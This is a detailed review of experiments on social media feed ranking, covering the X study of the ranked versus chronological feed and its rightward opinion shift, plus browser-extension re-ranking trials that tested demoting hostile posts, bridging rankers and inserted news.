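X users could switch between the ranked "For you" tab and the chronological "Following" tab, so the researchers did not need X's cooperation. Through the polling company YouGov, they recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month and asked in a first survey which tab they normally used. They randomly assigned each person to one tab and offered $2.50 for keeping to it and completing a second survey about seven weeks later. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 completed the second.

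At the start, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, the default, and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment within each group created two separate experiments. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 580 switched to the ranked feed and 626 stayed, and comparing them gives the effect of switching ranking on. Among people who started on the ranked feed, 1,841 switched to the chronological feed and 1,918 stayed, which gives the effect of switching it off. Each comparison includes only people who started on the same feed, so it is not biased by any differences between people who choose a chronological feed and other users.

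### Opinions moved in one direction only

The first two columns of figures belong to the switching-on experiment and the last two to the switching-off experiment:

| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Republican share of policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
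| Considered investigating Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had no positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Switching ranking on increased the share of Republican issues, such as inflation, immigration and crime, among people's policy priorities by 4.7 percentage points. Each person had three priorities, so this is equivalent to one person in seven replacing a non-Republican priority with a Republican one. The proportion who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose by 5.5 points, and the proportion without a positive view of Ukraine's president rose by 7.4 points.

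Gauthier and colleagues also combined related questions into broader measures. Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 SD, conservative priorities by 0.11, rejection of the Trump investigations by 0.08 and pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine by 0.12. They also built one index from all the questions on policy and current news, to guard against false positives from testing many outcomes, and it rose by 0.12 SD (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes, and the 0.06 SD fall in engagement could be due to chance. A combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization changed by less than 0.005 SD in both experiments, and well-being did not change significantly in either.

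The effects of switching the algorithm on and off differ in size, though one being statistically significant and the other not wouldn't be enough to show this. The published P value for switching off implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 SD on the attitude index. A full reversal of the effect of switching on would be −0.12 SD, far outside that interval.

The main finding depends on splitting participants by their initial feed. The trial's public registration, *Social Media, Well-being, and Political Attitudes* (Hodler, 2023), describes a single comparison of everyone on the ranked feed with everyone on the chronological one, and does not mention the split. Three-quarters of the participants started on the ranked feed, and weighting the two estimates by group size gives an overall effect of about 0.02 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero. The split is still legitimate,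 because the researchers recorded each participant's initial feed before assigning anyone. But co-author Philine Widmer said in *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (Dolan, 2026) that the asymmetry surprised them, so it would be more convincing if a second experiment designed to test it found the same result.

Widmer called the effects small by the usual conventions but pointed out that they appeared after just seven weeks, while people use ranked feeds for years. The table gives some reason to doubt that the effects keep growing. People who had been on the ranked feed all along were at most marginally more conservative than those who had just spent seven weeks on it. This comparison is not randomized, because the two groups had started on different feeds, but it is consistent with an effect that appears quickly and then levels off.

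### How followed accounts could preserve the effect

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Users find new accounts through the ranked feed, follow some of them, and keep seeing their posts after the ranking is turned off.

To see what ranking changed, the researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts under each tab. At the start, 784 people ran it, and 599 did so at the end. The language model Llama 3 then labeled each post by political leaning and type of account:

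| Type of post | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| By conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% |
| By liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| By news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| By entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Ranking increased conservative posts by about a fifth and liberal ones by 3%, though liberal posts remained almost twice as common. It reduced news by much more than it increased either group of posts.

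Participants who switched ranking on were more likely to follow conservative activists than those who stayed on the chronological feed, by 0.18 SD. They were no more likely to follow liberal activists, although the ranked feed had shown more posts by both conservative and liberal activists. Switching ranking off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

The extension also saved the chronological feeds that people assigned to the ranked feed would have seen if they had switched back. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60%) higher in these feeds than in those of people who had kept the chronological setting throughout. No such difference existed before the experiment.

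If this explanation is right, an experiment that only switches ranking off will miss an effect that ranking has already had. Suppose two similar users follow the same activists after seeing them in a ranked feed, and a researcher then switches one user to a chronological feed. Both users still see the activists' posts, so their opinions may be equally conservative at the end, even if ranking moved both of them earlier. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why the chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram had no detectable political effect in 2020. They note that deactivating accounts, which also stops people from seeing posts by those they follow, reduced participants' reported support for Trump that year, although the result missed its preregistered threshold.

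This could explain missing effects on opinions about issues, but not the 2020 null result on affective polarization. On X, even switching ranking on didn't change affective polarization, so the followed accounts had no effect to preserve.

The evidence that the effects on opinion persist is also indirect. Nobody in the experiment switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one and back again, so the researchers did not observe persistence but inferred it from the accounts participants followed and from the saved chronological feeds. Some summaries make the evidence sound more direct, such as Nature Asia's, which says the effects "endure even after algorithmic curation is removed". A direct test would take people who had just spent seven weeks with ranking on, switch it off for a random half, and survey everyone again some weeks later.

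The evidence on follows comes from few people, because participants had to share their account names and only 556 of those who started on the chronological feed did. About 32 of the 270 who switched to ranking followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with about 23 of the 286 who stayed on the chronological feed. That difference of 3.7 percentage points is half the size of the change in opinions of Zelensky. People who newly followed conservative accounts could therefore sustain only part of that change, unless those who already followed such accounts also added more of them. Both estimates have wide margins of error, so the gap between them could be much smaller.

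The opinion shift seems to have occurred almost entirely among Republicans and independents, even though the conservative share of political posts rose less for them (from 52.4% to 54.2%) than for Democrats (from 5.4% to 9.3%). Gauthier and colleagues suggest that Republicans and independents were more open to conservative messages, but warn that the sample is too small for reliable comparisons between subgroups. Losing news posts might also have mattered more than gaining conservative ones, but the experiment can't test this because both changes happened together.

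### People who had chosen a chronological feed

The asymmetry could also arise because the two experiments involved different people. Participants who started on the chronological feed must have chosen it at some point, since it was not the default. They were slightly older than the others and more likely to have a college degree (63% compared with 56%) and to use X for hard news (73% compared with 68%). People who depend on X for news may react more strongly when a new feed removes over half of the news they see.

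Gauthier and colleagues checked this by reweighting each group to match the other's demographic profile, and the asymmetry remained. They also used participants' characteristics to predict who would have chosen the chronological feed. People's responses differed significantly with their actual choice but not with their predicted choice. These checks rule out explanations based on age, education or the other traits in the survey. But the second result is also consistent with an unmeasured trait that affects both the choice of feed and the reaction to it. The researchers give a desire for control as an example. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, raised a similar concern about personality and political predispositions in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), a collection of expert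 reactions.

The persistence explanation may not fit these users. The ranked feed was the default, so many of them had presumably used it before they left it. If exposure has a lasting effect, they should already have been affected, and a second exposure should have had less effect. But they may have used it only briefly, or the ranker may have changed since then. The survey recorded which feed people were using in July 2023, which is not enough to reconstruct their earlier use.

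It is also uncertain how closely people kept to their assigned feed. In the second survey, 85% said they had used it always or most of the time. The extension confirmed the assigned setting for 89% of the people who ran it, but they were volunteers on desktop computers who knew the researchers would see the result. Lapses that were about as common among people told to switch on as among those told to switch off would make both effects look smaller, so they cannot create the asymmetry. Lapses that were much more common among people told to leave the ranked feed could contribute to it by hiding an effect of switching off, but they would have to be very common to hide an effect as large as that of switching on.

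Dropouts are a smaller concern. In Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?*, communication researcher Judith Möller found it striking that people who had to change feeds were more likely to leave the experiment, though she considered the method very sound overall. The dropout rates were 22.7% for those who had to switch and 20.9% for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.077). Gauthier and colleagues calculated how far selective dropout could have changed their estimates and concluded that it does not explain the results.

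### Where the conservative tilt came from

Optimizing for engagement is one possible cause of the tilt. The median post in the ranked feed had 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological feed, so the ranker favored posts that get responses. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the most engaging political content on X in this period happened to be conservative, and that the change in attitudes may be a by-product of the competition for attention. The earlier finding that Twitter's ranking already favored the mainstream right in 2020, before Elon Musk owned the company, supports this view.

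The weights could be responsible instead. X weighted replies heavily in 2023, which would favor conservative posts if they started more arguments. The feed data give little sign of this, since posts averaged 5.5 comments per 100 likes in the ranked feed and 5.2 in the chronological feed. This check is crude because the ranker predicts whether a particular user will reply, and a post's total comments reveal little about that. Li and Gao note that the release of X's code in March 2023 made the ranking system publicly auditable, but X could have changed the weights before the experiment began in July.

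The supply of posts may also matter. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist at the Complutense University of Madrid, argued in the same collection of reactions that the algorithm silences traditional media and that more radical voices fill the gap. On this account, the algorithm will amplify conservatives in a country where they are the most active of these voices, but it could favor the left elsewhere.

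Part of the tilt could come from a ranking rule not based on politics. Ranking cut the share of posts from liberal news outlets by 56% and from conservative outlets by 59%. But participants' chronological feeds contained more than twice as much liberal news as conservative news, so the share of liberal news fell by 4.8 percentage points and that of conservative news by only 1.8.

The conservative share of political posts rose for both Democrats and Republicans, which makes simply mixing in posts from strangers a less convincing explanation. Mixing should pull everyone's feed toward the platform's average, making Democrats' feeds more conservative and Republicans' feeds less so. Mixing alone could raise the conservative share for both groups only if the strangers' political posts were more conservative than those that Republicans and independents already saw. Morosini and colleagues found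 a similar boost for accounts of both leanings in 2024.

Musk's choices as owner are the most contentious possible explanation. The experiment began more than six months after he bought Twitter and about a year before he endorsed Trump. The 2023 code boosted authors who paid for a blue checkmark, a business decision that would have tilted the feed toward conservatives if they were more likely to pay. Timothy Graham of the Queensland University of Technology reports a more suspicious pattern from the following year. After Musk endorsed Trump on 13 July 2024, views of Musk's posts rose by 138% and reposts by 238%, far more than for other prominent political accounts, and right-leaning accounts gained visibility relative to progressive ones. But a gunman had tried to kill Trump the same day, which would have drawn attention to Trump's supporters under almost any ranking. In February 2026 French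 police raided X's offices over suspected manipulation of its algorithm, according to Gizmodo's *X's Algorithm Pushes Users to Lean More Conservative, Researchers Find*. Musk called the investigation politically motivated. None of this establishes what X was doing in the summer of 2023.

The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because switching tabs changed all of these elements at once. Researchers could vary them one at a time, for instance by removing only the checkmark boost, but they would need X's cooperation or have to rebuild the ranker themselves.

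### Whether a change of opinion is a harm

Caring more about immigration or inflation is not in itself a harm, nor is thinking that prosecutors treated Trump unfairly. Someone who counts these changes as harms because they dislike the opinions would have to count a shift to the left as a benefit. The experiment measured two of the harms that critics usually attribute to ranking, hostility between parties and poor well-being, and found no effect on either.

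The way opinions changed is easier to object to. Users may believe their feed is neutral when it favors one side, and few would have agreed to let it change their views on a war. Milli and colleagues found earlier in 2023 that Twitter's users did not prefer the political tweets its ranking selected, so it is hard to defend the tilt as giving people what they want. But newspapers and friends also change people's opinions without asking, and Möller notes that media of all kinds influence which issues people consider important. The objection is strongest if a platform's owner deliberately sets the direction, but the experiment could not determine whether that happened.

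X has so many users that even a small shift is politically relevant. Laspra cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 21% of American adults said they used X. That is about 54 million people, including many journalists and politicians. Multiplying the experiment's estimates by 54 million would exaggerate the total effect, because the participants were fairly active users and Gauthier and colleagues expect weaker effects on people who open the app less often.

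Möller considers the demotion of news organizations particularly problematic because people on the ranked feed saw less material that journalists had checked. Hodler told the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) that he was shocked to see the algorithm promote "simplistic and often polarizing statements" over high-quality journalism. The loss of news is a more plausible harm than the shift in opinion, since being less informed can hurt people of any political leaning. But the researchers classified posts by leaning and type of account, did not rate their accuracy, and reported no test of participants' factual knowledge. The survey answers would look the same whether a participant became more critical of Zelensky after believing a false story or after learning of a real failing.

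## Experiments that re-rank feeds toward other goals

Gauthier and colleagues could compare only the two feeds that X offered. Other researchers have tested rankings that no platform offers by rewriting feeds in volunteers' browsers. In the largest of these experiments, five alternative rankings reduced affective polarization by an average of about 0.03 SD.

### Rewriting a feed in the browser

When someone opens X on a computer, the web page requests posts from X's servers and receives a structured list. A browser extension can catch that list before the page displays it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built such an extension for an experiment they report in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). It works in four steps:

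1. The extension intercepts a batch of 35 posts, about 5 of them advertisements, and sends it to the researchers' server.
2. A small language model picks out the political posts.
3. A larger one, GPT-3.5, answers eight yes-or-no questions about each political post.
4. The server moves posts up or down according to the answers and returns the list, which the page displays as if it had come straight from X.

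This process adds about three seconds when the feed first loads. Feeds in the control groups go through the same process but keep their original order, so the delay cannot explain any difference between the groups.

X's engagement-based ranking chooses the 35 posts from a much larger pool before the extension receives them. The extension then applies the researchers' goal to that selection. Posts that this goal does not affect stay in the order X gave them, and a civil post that X left out cannot appear unless the researchers add it from another source.

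### Less and more hostility on X

Piccardi and colleagues took their eight questions from earlier research on threats to democracy. The questions ask whether a post expresses:

- dislike of opposing partisans
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- reluctance to have personal contact with the other side
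- skepticism about facts that favor the other side

They treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of these. Before the treatment began, 32% of the posts that participants viewed were political, and about a third of those were hostile. Hostile political posts therefore made up 10.6% of the feed, or about 17 of the 158 posts the average participant viewed each day.

The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans recruited in July and August 2024. They saw their normal feeds for three days, then spent seven days in a treatment or control group. The researchers ran two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In the first (727 people), the server pushed hostile posts far down the feed. A post in third place that met five of the criteria moved down by 150 places, more than most people scroll in a day. In the second (529 people), the server inserted hostile posts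 that X had recently recommended to other participants from the same party. Exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% in the first experiment and rose by 23% in the second.

| Outcome (0–100 scales) | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party, day after the experiment | +2.11 (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked within the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
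| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey, when people reported how often they had felt each emotion over the week. Calm and excitement did not change in either experiment.

The intervals for the final survey almost reach zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are more convincing, because the two experiments had different participants and moved warmth in opposite directions. Participants were also unlikely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. About 74% said the extension had not affected their experience of X, and the researchers could not predict from participants' comments which group they had been in.

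Oddly, a 23% increase had about as much effect as a 91% decrease. The inserted posts came from the 100 with the highest hostility scores, so they may have been more hostile than the posts the first experiment pushed down. With intervals this wide, the similarity could also be a coincidence.

Neither experiment significantly changed how often people visited X, how long they stayed or how often they liked and reposted. But people who saw fewer hostile posts averaged 42.2 minutes a day on X, compared with 46.8 in the control group. A 10% drop would matter a great deal to a platform, but the experiment was too small to tell whether this one was real (P = 0.10).

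### Two meanings of bridging

Bridging means favoring posts that people on both sides of a divide are likely to value. Polis, an online tool for public consultations, does this by multiplying approval rates. With two groups, the formula is:

score = (share of group 1 that approves) × (share of group 2 that approves)

Suppose that 90% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans approve of one post, and 50% of each approve of another. If the groups are equal in size, the first post has more approval overall (55% against 50%). But the second ranks higher because its bridging score, the product of the two approval rates, is 0.25, while the first post's is 0.18. X's Community Notes, which attaches users' corrections to misleading posts, relies on the same idea.

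Researchers also apply the term to posts with qualities, such as curiosity and compassion, that they expect to improve relations between opposing sides. A post can fit one meaning but not the other. For example, a compassionate post about abortion may appeal to only one side, while a puppy video may appeal to both without improving relations between them.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested both kinds of bridging and three other ideas on Facebook, X and Reddit. They held a competition for alternative rankers, chose three entries with the help of expert judges and added two rankers of their own:

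- **Uprank Bridging** reorders posts and comments by their average score for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. The scores come from classifiers built by Jigsaw, a Google unit that partly funded this ranker and the next.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** uses the same average but subtracts points for insults, threats, fearmongering, moral outrage and similar qualities.
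- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaces the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with posts that contradict expectations about liberals or conservatives, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
- **Diverse Approval** replaces posts about political and social issues with others on such issues that GPT-4o-mini predicts both average Democrats and average Republicans would find valuable, interesting and engaging.
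- **Add News** inserts stories from 95 outlets that two rating companies consider reliable. A quarter of the stories come from outlets on the left, half from moderate ones and a quarter from the right, and they make up at most 15% of the feed.

The first two rankers only reorder the posts the platform delivers, as Piccardi and colleagues' first experiment did. The other three add new posts, so they also change the set of posts being ranked.

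The extension ran from September 2024 to February 2025 for 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 were in the control group. Across all five rankers, the index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.003 to 0.051. The index combines feeling thermometers with questions about having friends in each party. On the thermometers alone, the gap between warmth toward one's own party and toward the other shrank by 1.5 degrees out of about 40, but this change was not significant at the usual threshold. General trust in people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

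The table gives the results for each ranker, with an asterisk for those significant at the 5% level:

| Ranker | Polarization (SD) | Experience on the platforms (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
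| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |

All five estimates show a reduction in polarization. The reduction was statistically significant for two of the rankers individually, but the experiment was too small to establish that these two worked better than the other three.

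The experience index asks whether people had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively or seen content they considered bad for the world. It got worse by 0.038 SD overall, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. This result would survive a strict correction for the eight survey outcomes that the researchers tested, but the fall in polarization would not. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that more news about the other side may be depressing, and adds that the team had no cycle of user testing to improve the rankers.

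Well-being did not change, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than about 0.04 SD. Empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence and knowledge of the news did not change significantly either. Even Add News did not improve news knowledge, but the test used only five headlines per survey and could easily have missed a small gain.

Stray and colleagues report that time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. They present these as averages for all five rankers, but their supplementary tables give nearly the same figures for the two Jigsaw-based rankers alone. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives a rise of only 0.13 minutes on X. The discrepancy probably arises because the other three rankers started a month later and the statistical model compared people only with others who had the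 same official start date. Almost nobody in the control group had the later date. The reported rise on X therefore reflects the effect of reordering posts by tone, and Diverse Approval had the opposite effect.

The six months are also the length of the whole deployment. The polarization estimate combines a survey just before the November election with another in January. By the first survey, three of the rankers had been running for about four weeks on X and Reddit and, for many participants, less than two weeks on Facebook. By January, participants had used the new rankings for three to four months.

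### Beliefs after three posts

Agreement is undesirable when people agree on a wrong answer to a factual question, such as how far the sea will rise by 2100. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, therefore tested bridging alongside "intelligence-based" ranking, which aims at accurate beliefs. They collected their data in May and June 2023 and published a further version of the paper in 2026.

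This experiment did not touch anyone's real feed. First, 497 Americans voted on 72 short arguments about six topics, choosing to upvote, downvote or pass. Then 995 others gave their opinion on each topic from 0 to 100, read a "feed" of three of these arguments and gave their opinion again. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five ways of choosing the three posts:

- **Random:** any three of the twelve arguments on the topic.
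- **Plain engagement:** the posts with the most votes, counting upvotes and downvotes together.
- **Personalized engagement:** for liberals, the posts with the most upvotes from liberals, and likewise for conservatives.
- **Bridging:** the posts whose upvotes came most evenly from liberals and conservatives.
- **Intelligence-based:** for liberals, the posts that conservatives upvoted and liberals passed over, and the reverse for conservatives. The idea is to show people inconvenient facts that their own side ignores.

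Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The other three were predictions, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. To compare two methods, Burton and colleagues repeatedly drew a group of 100 people from each and recorded which group had changed for the better. A result of 50% means no difference:

| Compared with | Bridging gave more consensus | Intelligence-based gave more accurate group averages | Intelligence-based gave more accurate individuals |
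|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Plain engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Random | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Bridging | | 57% | 59% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% | | |

The researchers describe this as partial support for both alternatives, but their criterion was lenient, since an alternative only had to beat one of the other four methods. Bridging did better than personalized engagement and worse than everything else, including a random choice. Intelligence-based ranking did much worse than plain engagement, whose posts participants considered the least civil and the most emotional.

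Participants rated the posts in the personalized feed as the most insightful and gave them the most upvotes. Burton and colleagues conclude that this feed also led to the least consensus and the least accurate beliefs. The conclusion about consensus is better supported, because intelligence-based ranking beat the random feed on accuracy by more than it beat the personalized one. The ratings still point to a risk in ranking by what users say they value, as Milli and colleagues did, because people may value being told that they are right.

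The accuracy results depend on only three predictions. If the most popular arguments on a topic happened to favor the side that turned out to be right, ranking by engagement alone would appear accurate by luck. Each method also had only about 200 participants, so any two groups of 100 drawn from them shared about half their members. The percentages describe these 995 people well but are less reliable for predicting the results of a new sample.

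### Why the effects differ in size

Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the 2.1 degrees is a change in warmth toward the other party alone. The 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other, and about half of the corresponding change in the index came from people cooling toward their own party. Measured only by warmth toward the other party, the Challenge's effect was probably closer to a third of the earlier one than to two-thirds.

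The amount of exposure could explain much of this. Piccardi and colleagues admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political and told them to use X in the browser every day. These participants averaged 44 minutes a day. Participants in the Challenge averaged less than 9 minutes a day across all three platforms on the computers where the extension could work. When Stray and colleagues excluded everyone who had used X at the start, the estimated fall in polarization was 0.015 SD and no longer significant.

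Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X differed in a similar way from the 2020 Facebook experiments that produced null results. Political posts made up about a third of their participants' feeds, compared with 7% of the median American's Facebook feed. They changed about a tenth of the feed by removing hostile posts, whereas Nyhan and colleagues removed very few uncivil posts when they demoted like-minded sources on Facebook.

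The Challenge's result is more consistent with the 2020 studies than the words "significant" and "null" suggest. It is slightly smaller than the effect Allcott and colleagues estimated for leaving Facebook, and that effect failed their stricter test. But removing reshares seems to have had less effect than the new rankers, since the interval for the reshare estimate excludes a fall as large as 0.027 SD. This supports the Challenge team's view that the 2020 experiments found nothing mainly because they tested different changes.

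All these effects are smaller than those of other methods of reducing hostility between parties, such as talking with someone from the other side. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which such methods narrowed the gap by an average of 5.4 degrees. The effects of a single session tend to fade, but a platform can leave a new ranking in place indefinitely. Burton and colleagues' figures don't belong in this comparison because they describe participants' opinions seconds after they read three posts.

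### Who took part and what the classifiers measured

The extensions could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. The estimates are therefore probably too low for the people who took part, since they also saw ordinary feeds on other devices. This limitation also makes the participants unusual; Stray and colleagues kept 3.7% of the more than 250,000 people they screened.

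Of the 17,095 people who installed the Challenge's extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and completed a survey, and only 3,739 answered the final survey in January. Early dropout cannot bias the comparison, because nobody's feed changed in the first two weeks. Later dropout could, if a ranker drove away the people it annoyed most. But people in the treatment and control groups completed surveys at almost the same rate, and Piccardi and colleagues found no sign of uneven dropout either.

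Mistakes by the classifiers are harder to assess. Random mislabeling weakens the treatment, so a more accurate model would have a larger effect. Systematic mistakes are worse because they change what the experiment tests. Piccardi and colleagues checked their political classifier against human labels, and it scored about 91% on a standard measure that combines missed posts and false alarms. For the eight questions, they relied on an earlier study in which a language model's answers agreed well with people's. The team behind Diverse Approval did not systematically check whether GPT-4o-mini could predict what Democrats and Republicans value. That ranker had the smallest effect on polarization, which may be because the predictions were poor rather than because bridging doesn't work.

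Somebody also has to decide what counts as prosocial. To detect "skepticism about facts that favor the other side", a model must classify some claims as facts. GPT-3.5 labeled 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds as hostile and 29% of those in Democrats' feeds, so demoting hostile posts would affect Republicans' feeds more. The gap could reflect a real difference in the posts or a bias in the model. Penalizing moral outrage would also penalize outrage at corruption and abuse, a problem Facebook's employees debated over the angry reaction.

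Bridging by approval avoids some of these judgments, because users on both sides decide what they value. But the designer still chooses which divide to bridge. In a ranking built around Democrats and Republicans, a post that matters only to a small minority may rank low even if nobody objects to it.

### Whether authors would game the new goals

Like the 2020 studies, these experiments involved too few people to give users a reason to change what they post, so the results don't include any effects such changes would have.

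Stray and colleagues expect that people would adapt in helpful ways if a whole platform rewarded constructive posts. Journalists and politicians would write more of them, and users who became less polarized would share less polarizing material.

But authors respond to the score, whatever its designers intended. The original plan for the two Jigsaw-based rankers included a classifier for nuance, which the team removed after finding that it mostly measured comment length. On a real platform, authors would soon have learned to write long comments. The remaining classifiers give higher scores to personal stories and expressions of respect, which a campaign could add to its posts without becoming any more honest. Goodhart's law predicts this kind of failure when people optimize for a proxy.

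Add News would be harder to game in this way because it selects by outlet rather than by phrasing. Its weak point is its reliance on two companies to rate the outlets, since their ratings would determine which outlets reach millions of readers.

Members of the Challenge team are now building GreenEarth, open-source software for running such rankers on Bluesky, a social network that lets users choose among feeds made by third parties. If enough people adopt one of these feeds, authors will have a reason to adapt to it. But comparing the feed's users with everyone else would be unreliable, because the users will have chosen the feed rather than been assigned to it.

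Commercial platforms have less reason to re-rank feeds toward other goals. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026), co-author Philipp Lorenz-Spreen says there is little value in an algorithm that enables better discussions "if users just leave the platform". Burton and his colleagues therefore suggest in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* that regulation may be necessary.

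### What re-ranking implies about the cause

The metric explanation predicts that harm falls when a ranker optimizes for a different goal, and hostility between the parties did fall. The clearest cases are Piccardi and colleagues' first experiment and the ranker that demoted toxic posts, because both kept the platform's own candidate posts and changed only their order. Burton and colleagues' experiment also supports the explanation, because its two engagement feeds both maximized votes but had very different effects depending on whose votes counted and whether downvotes were included.

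However, moving hostile posts down would make people warmer toward the other party wherever those posts came from, even in a chronological feed where friends had posted many of them. Blaming the engagement metric also requires showing that it puts more of these posts in the feed. The audits of Twitter and X found that it did. Piccardi and colleagues' data are less clear. Participants liked 5.1% of the political posts they viewed and 4.3% of the others, but they liked hostile political posts less often than other political posts (4.6% against 5.2%). Ranking by likes would therefore promote political posts in general, but not hostile ones in particular. Ranking by replies might favor hostile posts, but this comparison did not include replies.

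Gauthier and colleagues' experiment is also hard to reconcile with the other findings. If X's ranking increases hostile posts and hostile posts make people colder toward the other party, then switching the ranking on should have increased affective polarization, but it did not. The increase in hostile posts that participants saw may have been too small, or the ranked feed may have been more entertaining, which offset the effect of those posts.

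These experiments only partly contradict the view that neither optimization nor the metric is to blame. Changing the order of posts had an effect while people's friends and the supply of posts stayed the same, so ranking matters. But a ranker that hides hostile posts may be overriding what users chose to follow, and none of these experiments included a question about whether people had wanted to see the posts that disappeared.

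These experiments provide the weakest test of the case against optimization itself. Like the stated-preference feed that Milli and colleagues built, their rankers had far fewer posts to choose from than a platform does, so a goal that worked here could still fail if a platform optimized for it with many more posts. The worse experiences under Add News and Challenging Stereotypes may be an early sign of such failure, since neither ranker took account of whether people enjoyed their feeds.

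Some evidence also suggests that X was not optimizing engagement very effectively. The two rankers that reordered posts by tone did not use predicted engagement, but together they increased the number of actions people took on X by about 20% and also increased the time they spent there. If X's order had been close to the best for engagement, reordering the posts should have reduced both. Stray and colleagues do not know why this happened on X and not on Facebook. Because X weights actions unequally, a feed that maximizes its score may not produce the most actions or the longest visits.
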